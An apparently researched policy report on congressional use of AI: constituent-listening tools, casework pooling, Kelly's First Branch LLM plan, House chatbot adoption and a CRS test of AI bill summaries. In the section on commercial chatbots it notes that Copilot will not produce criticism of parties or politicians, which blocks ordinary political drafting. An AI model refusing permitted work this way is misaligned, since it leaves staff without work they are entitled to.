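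Kelly thinks deliberative technology could also let members hear from more people without exposing anyone to more danger. Members now often need security guards at public events, and in tense weeks some offices let calls go to voicemail. The Capitol Police budget has grown by more than 70 percent since the January 2021 attack.

One staff member suggested to Kelly that Fora would be useful for a roundtable on mental health with the congressman, social workers, teachers and people who had lived through a crisis. Suppose the office held one, with 30 people in five groups. A facilitator asks each group where people looked for help and what got in their way. Fora records and transcribes the answers, and the AI groups related passages under headings such as long waits for a first appointment or confusion about insurance.

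A staffer then opens the passages about waiting and plays the clips. Four of the groups raised the subject, but one teacher was complaining about the distance to the nearest clinic, so the staffer moves that passage. The staffer writes a one-page note for the legislative staff in Washington that covers the problem, how many groups raised it, where people disagreed and who was missing from the room. It ends with the federal program that might be responsible and a question for the member to ask the agency.

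AI saves time in the middle of this process, where somebody would otherwise have to read five transcripts. People still have to choose the guests, correct the themes and work out what Congress could do about them. The finished note would also need the link between district staff and bill drafters that Kelly found missing in 2019.

### What the interviews can show

Kelly bases the report on more than 100 interviews with congressional staff, starting in 2010, on Capitol Hill and in districts in several states. Most of the findings about deliberative tools come from interviews with four New England district offices in 2023 and 2024. Staff liked Fora's maps and short videos, and they wanted to reach people they seldom hear from, such as recent immigrants and low-income or rural residents. They insisted that any new tool fit the way they already work. Some asked who would store the recordings,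 who could open them and what would happen to them later.

The only trial of Fora on Capitol Hill took place in one member's office in June 2024 and dealt with how the office takes in interns. It let staff see the software work but did not test whether Fora could bring constituents' views into a bill.

Kelly did the New England interviews with the MIT center that helped create Fora. People tend to be polite about a tool when its makers are involved in the interview, though the staff's answers could still be accurate. The report also has no comparison group and doesn't measure effects on legislation. It does show that some offices are willing to try the technology, which is useful to know before paying for a larger trial.

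### Stronger evidence from town halls

Researchers at Ohio State University have run field experiments on what they call deliberative town halls for nineteen years. *The Future of Constituent Engagement* (Neblo, 2025) presented the results to the House modernization subcommittee for its hearing on December 17, 2025. Anyone can attend an ordinary town hall, but for a deliberative one the researchers personally invite a random sample of the member's constituents. These constituents discuss an issue with the member in a moderated online meeting. The researchers survey them beforehand and again about two weeks later. They also survey a control group.

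Neblo testified that 94 percent of participants called the forums very valuable for democracy and wanted to take part in more. In the first study, people submitted over 1,400 questions, and the moderators didn't have to remove any for abuse. Neblo also said that two weeks after a bipartisan forum with the Select Committee's leaders, Derek Kilmer and William Timmons, participants' dislike of the other party had fallen to the level of 38 years earlier.

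These are Neblo's own accounts of a method he helped develop, and the 94 percent covers only people who accepted the invitation. Even so, random invitations and control groups make this much better evidence than interviews about a tool that few of the staff had used. Most of the measured benefits are in what citizens know and feel, and in how they vote. Neblo also says no member has ever lost constituents' trust or approval by holding a forum. The closest thing to an effect on policy was in Chile, where support for a common pension fund rose by seven percent after the forums and legislators then pursued a policy based on the findings.

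The experiments support Kelly's preference for discussion over mass mail. They don't show that Fora works, because they tested a conversation with a member of Congress rather than an AI summary of a conversation the member may have missed.

Random invitations also help with the problem of forged letters. Stephanie Bice, who chairs the subcommittee, asked how the researchers knew that participants lived in the district. Neblo explained that each person gets a verified link. Somebody could pass a link to a friend, but a consultant could not use the system to add 20,000 voices. But constituents speak only when a member asks them to. The right to petition belongs to anybody with a grievance, including people whose representative doesn't want to hear it, so Congress would need an open channel as well. Kelly doesn't say how members should weigh invited views against those from the open channel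 when they conflict.

### What else the House heard in December 2025

The survey Neblo's institute ran for the hearing helps explain why so few people contact Congress. Of 1,001 adults, about 22 percent said they had contacted a member in the past year, and Neblo thinks the true figure is closer to one in seven. Among those who had not, more than 40 percent believed members didn't care about their concerns. Yet over 70 percent of all respondents said they would like to talk with members about important issues. Neblo acknowledges that people often promise more civic activity than they deliver.

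Respondents liked moderated town halls best and AI chatbots least. Neblo told members that 80 percent of citizens found chatbots unacceptable for matters of substance, according to the Committee on House Administration's transcript, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress* (2026). The written testimony doesn't quite support this. It reports that 21 percent thought a chatbot would be effective, but the rest include people who were neutral or had no opinion.

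In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Beth Simone Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, proposed a trial the committee could begin at once. To start, the public would suggest questions for witnesses at a few hearings. AI would remove duplicates and group the rest by theme, and the committee would decide which to ask. In recommendations 174 and 176, the Select Committee asks the House to study platforms for public comment on bills and on committee business.

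Her model is the Brazilian Senate, which has taken questions this way since 2015. In 2024 it received 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, and Noveck says senators responded to about 90 percent of them. When staff are late with the list, committee chairs call to ask for it. Staff also write to people who took part in earlier hearings on related subjects, which raises participation three- or fourfold.

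Noveck thinks the wording of the request matters as much as the software. People will often supply facts rather than opinions if they are asked which provision affects them, and how, instead of what they think. A committee working on an AI bill could ask small companies which testing rule they couldn't afford to follow, and learn more than it would from 20,000 letters for or against regulation. This approach is close to Kelly's case for curation.

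### Objections to AI-assisted listening

The people who take part may not resemble the district. Field hearings and Fora seek out people whom Congress seldom hears. This can uncover a problem, but it is a poor way to learn how common the problem is. Inviting people at random gives a more representative group, although some will always decline. The present channels are a low standard to compare against, however. In the survey data from IDEA (2025), Neblo's institute, only 219 respondents had contacted a member, and 15.6 percent of those, or about 3 percent of everyone surveyed, had been to a town hall in person. Norma Torres, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told the hearing that nearly one in three working Americans have very few digital skills, and that a faster system that still excludes people "is not progress."

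AI may also distort what people said. Noveck would let it sort and organize comments but never make decisions, and would leave staff in control. That is sensible, but sorting involves judgment too. A staffer who reads only the five largest themes will miss an unusual complaint that the software filed under something else. After the Los Angeles wildfires, the organizers of a California state project used AI to rewrite residents' responses as policy recommendations in a standard format. Such rewriting can easily turn a hesitant remark into a firm demand. Fora's audio clips help staff check a theme against the speaker's own words, but staff would have to go back to the full recordings to find what the software left out. None of the witnesses offered a test of how often such summaries go wrong.

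Members may ignore the results. More than 460,000 people joined Madrid's online platform for citizens' proposals and submitted over 28,000 ideas in seven years, of which the city enacted one. Noveck blames the design, which required each proposal to win the support of 1 percent of the population and then wait more than a year.

McDonald (2021), in *Constituent Communication in Representative Democracy*, tested a week-long online forum between constituents and a congressional office. Participants felt strongly that they had an impact, but McDonald found no evidence that they did, and the member of Congress did not attend.

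Kelly advises organizers to follow the member's lead by choosing subjects the member already cares about and inviting the member to participate. This makes members more likely to listen, but it also lets them avoid the subjects on which they most need to hear complaints. Noveck's pilot has the same limit, since committees would not have to use any of the public's questions.

Finally, the House may not be able to manage the tools. Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation told the hearing that approving a new one can take a year, which is half a House member's term. Constituents' data sits in a few companies' proprietary systems, so other developers can't easily build on it. Ken Ward, who runs the House's digital service, proposed moving the data to storage that the House controls, where each member would decide which companies could use it. He expects this to take several years.

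Kelly suggests that pilots begin with public events, which aren't subject to the strict rules for casework. That would work for a meeting about a farm bill. But at a roundtable on mental health, people might describe a suicide attempt or a child's diagnosis, and they would need to know before they spoke whether the recording would go into a permanent public archive.

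## How should Congress itself use AI?

In September 2024, Kelly sketched the First Branch LLM for Tech Policy Press, a public AI system that would include a permanent archive of constituents' accounts. The "First Branch" is Congress, which the Constitution establishes in Article I. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and analyze language.

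Kelly drew the system as a map with three parts. The left side shows the sources a member deals with during a working day on Capitol Hill, which constantly produce material that other offices can't easily use. The right side shows the members' home districts, where nonprofits and discussion platforms would help members record what people say and confirm who said it. The middle shows the "First Branch Sandbox," a shared space for trying out better ways to store, sort and share all this material. The sandbox would also draw on the Library of Congress, which already keeps collections of personal accounts from veterans and from the COVID-19 pandemic, and on the federal depository libraries in every state.

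The Constituent Voice Archive is the part that matters most to Kelly. It would hold the results of public meetings, much as the Congressional Record holds floor debates, and members could use it to correct course between elections. In the note to her *First Branch LLM Concept map*, she returns to her 2023 point about the value of showing up in person.

Most of Kelly's proposal is a plan for collecting and organizing data. She says little about the model itself, such as who would build it or what a staffer would ask it. She presents the system as an idea meant to start a national conversation and concedes that it would be costly.

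### Pooling veterans' and Social Security cases

Every member's office helps people with veterans' benefits, Social Security and federal grants, but each office keeps its own records. Kelly would, for example, remove the identifying details and put the cases in a resource that all members could use.

Suppose a veteran in Ohio has waited eight months for a decision on a disability claim. A caseworker in a congressional office records the agency, the program, the problem and the date, but keeps the veteran's name in the office's own files. Sixty other congressional offices have recorded the same delay, and most of the claims went through one regional benefits office. Each member alone would have seen two or three constituents who seemed unlucky, but with the combined records a committee can ask the Department of Veterans Affairs about the regional office. An ordinary database could count the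 cases, while AI could sort the caseworkers' notes into categories and let staff ask questions in plain English.

The House is already building something like this. In 2022 its modernization committee recommended an optional system for sharing anonymized cases, and the House Digital Service, an in-house technology team, has worked on it since 2024, according to Government Executive's *A developing database of constituent complaints to Congress* (2025). The tool is called CaseCompass. Offices labeled the same problems differently, so a group of caseworkers first had to agree on one list of programs and issues, according to the Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2025). The earlier dashboard could sort cases only by federal agency. The current pilot has four levels of detail and uses AI to tag cases, according to the Office of the Chief Administrative Officer's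 *Semiannual Report* (2026). Eighteen of the House's 441 member offices are taking part.

So Kelly's idea is feasible but slow. In *Testimony Related to Strengthening Congressional Casework*, Meeker (2026), a former caseworker now at the POPVOX Foundation, told House appropriators that CaseCompass still needs somebody to maintain the categories and check the data. Meeker asked for a small office to do this, starting with one employee. The data will also need careful reading, because a rise in complaints may mean that an agency has got worse, or only that more people have learned their member of Congress can help. Somebody at the agency also has to respond, and Government Executive reports that the Social Security office handling congressional casework shrank from around 50 employees to as few as three.

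### What Kelly asked the House to fund

In her March 2026 testimony, Kelly made four requests of $10 million each:

- The House's modernization account would rise to $10 million, to expand successful technology pilots. One example is an electronic system for committees to make submissions to the House.
- The Clerk of the House would get $10 million more for structured legislative data, inventories of existing data, and standards that let different agencies' systems work together.
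- The House Digital Service would get an additional $10 million.
- The committee staffing money would also cover pilots that gather and analyze evidence from the public.

Kelly's last request, which had no dollar figure, was for the subcommittee to begin exploring public-interest AI tools "trained exclusively on congressional information." These would help staff navigate complex policy while keeping Congress's data secure and Congress independent of commercial platforms. Putting AI last makes sense because it can't reliably search records that aren't in a consistent form. But the sums she did request are ambitious for a House that gave its modernization account $4 million for fiscal 2026.

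### Should the model learn only from Congress?

Taken literally, "trained exclusively" describes a model that learns only from bills, hearings, committee transcripts and reports by the Congressional Research Service (CRS). Developers train a language model by repeatedly having it predict the next piece of a text and adjusting it when it is wrong. Leading models learn from trillions of words. Congress's records are a tiny fraction of that, so a model trained on them alone would probably be poor. It could imitate the style of a bill, but it would learn only the chemistry or computing that had come up in Congress, including witnesses' mistakes along with their expertise. It could still make up a bill number, because this kind of training teaches a model to predict likely words, whether or not they are true.

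The alternative is retrieval, in which software finds relevant documents for a general model to use in its answer. If a staffer asks how a new bill would change disability claims, the software searches an approved collection, finds the bill, the current law and a CRS report, and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes an answer with citations. When a committee amends the bill, the Clerk can replace the document, and nobody has to retrain the model. The staffer can catch a misreading by opening the source, but will find it harder to notice that the search missed an important document.

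Retrieval is already practical. First Branch Forecast's *No Longer Scraping By* reports that in late 2025 the Government Publishing Office announced a server that lets AI platforms draw on its official documents.

Congress could also train a general model further on legislative text to teach it the jargon and the format of a good bill summary. Participants in the House's 2024 hackathon wanted a broader model than Kelly's wording allows. The House's *Congressional Hackathon Report* (2025) recommends a congressional LLM that combines legislative sources with "internet knowledge, including census data."

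Kelly's aims don't require a model trained only on congressional material, though her phrase implies one. Later in the same testimony, she describes AI "trained on authoritative legislative sources," without the word "exclusively," and her 2024 plan depends on constituents' accounts as well as official records. Congress could install an open-weight model, which is a finished model that its developer publishes for others to run, on computers Congress controls and connect it to congressional records. That would give Kelly most of the independence she wants, with a far more capable system.

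In January 2024, the House's deputy chief administrative officer, John Clocker, said his office did not envision building an AI model from scratch, according to The Washington Times' *Can technology make Congress artificially intelligent?* (2024). Building one would have been the most expensive option.

### Who would control the data?

Bills and published hearings are public, but casework files and members' questions to CRS are not. CRS promises to keep those questions confidential. A model trained on private text may later repeat some of it, and engineers can't easily remove one person's story afterward. A retrieval system can check who is asking before it opens a file, and staff can delete the file. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare illness and a date can identify somebody in a small town.

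Members also control their own data, so CaseCompass is optional. The Senate leaves control to each senator and committee, which has complicated even adding Senate staff to a House directory, according to the Congressional Data Coalition. A First Branch LLM would therefore start with large, nonrandom gaps, since the offices that share data may differ from those that don't.

The older records are also uneven because they mostly contain the views of people Congress chose to hear. An AI system asked about farm labor might find far more testimony from growers than from farmworkers. Kelly intends the constituent archive to correct this imbalance, though it would overrepresent people with the time to attend a meeting.

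Kelly wants a "publicly maintained" system but doesn't name anyone to run it. Someone would have to decide which meetings belong in the archive, how people could correct their own words, and whether federal agencies or political campaigns could search it. The Clerk works only for the House. The Library of Congress serves both chambers but would need rules that both accept. The Committee on House Administration's *AI Flash Report* (2024) left related questions to the next Congress, including who should look after legislative data at this scale and whether the House could create a secure digital space for information from the public.

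### What Congress has adopted

Congress has mostly bought its AI from large technology companies. The House gave out its first 40 ChatGPT licenses in April 2023, according to Northeastern University's *How AI Can Help Reshape Congress*. That June it approved ChatGPT Plus for limited use, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers wrestle with congressional use of AI amid rising risk of deepfakes* (2024). It also extended the trial to 200 staff members, who sent back more than 200 examples of how they used it.

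The House took longer to approve Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Axios' *Congress bans staff use of Microsoft's AI Copilot* (2024) reported that the House was blocking the commercial version on its Windows devices. Eighteen months later the House adopted a version with stronger data protections and offered up to 6,000 one-year licenses, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that by August 2026 staff were using roughly half of the licenses and the House had extended the deal. Both chambers now allow Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini, and the House also allows Claude.

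The House issued its first AI policy in 2024. It sets out permitted and prohibited uses, allows faster approval for some tools, such as aids for people with disabilities, and calls for an annual review. The Committee on House Administration also had House offices and legislative agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In mid-2023, almost no such information was public. The committee found that software companies were adding AI to products the House already used, so staff could be using AI without opening a chatbot. It responded by watching software purchases more closely.

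Current guidance bars staff from giving constituents' information to a chatbot, using AI to make personnel decisions, or letting it finalize legislation. Most staff who spoke to The Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline. One aide had loaded years of text messages and contacts into a personal Claude account. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, broke no House rule when it submitted an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded."

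Congress has some tools of its own. The Clerk's Comparative Print Suite shows staff how two versions of a bill differ and how a bill would change existing law, and Senate staff have had access to it through a pilot. A CRS program finds similar passages in different bills. In July 2026 the House opened a secure sandbox where staff can build applications with help from House technical experts, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Subcommittee on Modernization & Innovation Announces Launch of House AI Innovators Pipeline* (2026). The same day, Stephanie Bice asked for money for Mia, an assistant connected to data across the House, according to the committee's *Chairwoman Bice Requests Funding for House AI Agent* (2026).

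House staff use the House sandbox to manage schedules, summarize bills and follow floor activity, whereas Kelly wants her sandbox to change how Congress shares information with the public.

The commercial chatbots are further from her proposal. Their makers have a direct stake in the AI laws Congress is writing. Staff can't enter constituents' information, so the chatbots can't help Congress find patterns in casework. Each office's conversations also add nothing to a shared memory. Copilot won't produce criticism of parties or politicians, which may prevent some abuse, but much of a legislature's ordinary work is political. Whoever sets such a limit decides part of what staff can write with the tool.

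### Why did most AI bill summaries fail at CRS?

Twelve analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) write the bill summaries on Congress.gov, and thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. At a House hearing on June 25, 2026, CRS director Karen Donfried described an attempt to use AI for this work. CRS had six AI products summarize about 1,000 bills, and employees reviewed the 3,000 resulting summaries. Less than 3 percent met the agency's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026).

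Published accounts of the hearing don't name the six products. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* says that Donfried's written testimony put the tests in fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024, and that CRS used free versions of popular platforms. FedScoop describes testing over two years. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* reported in March 2024 that CRS was already developing five models for summaries, which fits better with the fiscal 2024 date.

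If that date is right, the result is weak evidence about the AI available in late 2026, which is much more capable. The standard was also strict, because reviewers were judging whether a summary was fit to publish. A draft could fail over one wrong clause and still save an analyst an hour. Nobody has reported how long the failed drafts would have taken to fix, or how often analysts' own first drafts would have passed.

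Still, a summary has to explain how a bill would change existing law, and bills often change law by replacing a few words in a statute they don't quote. A chatbot given only the bill can't reliably work out the effect. Retrieval could help by supplying the statute, but it's unclear from the accounts whether CRS gave the products anything besides the bills.

CRS has since turned to smaller tasks, such as using AI to identify bills heading for a vote so that analysts can summarize them first. At the hearing, Bice asked whether CRS might build its own model. Donfried replied that CRS was working on its workflow for now, but could train a model on legislative data if the Library of Congress got money for an AI platform, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. The Library wants $5.4 million for the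 platform, and CRS wants another $1.6 million a year, partly for five data scientists and AI developers.

CRS compared free commercial products with its own standard, so the failed test doesn't show that this money would produce better summaries. To learn whether specialization helps, CRS would need to run a specialized model on the same bills.

### Commercial tools or public ones?

In March 2026 testimony, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation argued for adopting commercial AI faster. Companies improve their models so quickly, she said, that a custom model bought through a multiyear contract would be out of date before staff could use it. She also objected to the Library's position that CRS can't accept a single invented fact or bad citation. No AI system can be guaranteed to meet that standard, so an expensive platform held to it would go unused. Wilson asked for $500,000 to speed up House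 security reviews, with quick approval for low-risk tools and full scrutiny for those that handle sensitive data.

Delaying adoption has drawbacks too. The Brennan Center warned in 2024 about AI-assisted lobbying, and House officials worry about overseeing executive agencies that have better tools. A press secretary told The Washington Post that AI saves her three or four hours a week. If the approved tools are poor, more staff may turn to personal accounts, where the House has less control over its data.

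The argument for public tools is that Congress would control them. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a model or change how it answers. A company that a committee may regulate could also learn the committee's plans from its questions. Contracts can limit these risks, but Congress would have to trust the company to comply. If Congress ran an open-weight model itself, the questions would stay on its own computers, and outside researchers could test the exact version in use for partisan bias. At the June hearing, Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican, raised the possibility that chatbots give partisan answers. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reported that the acting Librarian of Congress, Robert Newlen, defended the platform request in similar terms, telling appropriators that "without an AI platform of our own, we will be left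 behind."

Public control has drawbacks. Congress would need engineers and computing power, and open-weight models usually trail the best commercial ones. Most open-weight models also come from companies, so Congress would inherit those companies' choices about how to train them.

Wilson's argument about obsolescence is strong against a custom model but much weaker against the rest of Kelly's plan. Clean records, common casework categories and clear permissions will work with whatever model comes next. Congress could pay for those first, use commercial models on public documents, and keep private casework on systems the House controls. This would also make it easier to change suppliers. Wilson wants $650,000 for eight support agencies to try at least two platforms each, so they don't commit to one company too early.

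CRS plans to spend twelve months of fiscal 2027 comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot, according to Legis1. All five are commercial products. Unless CRS adds an open-weight model that Congress could run itself, the comparison won't show how much quality Congress would give up for the independence Kelly wants.
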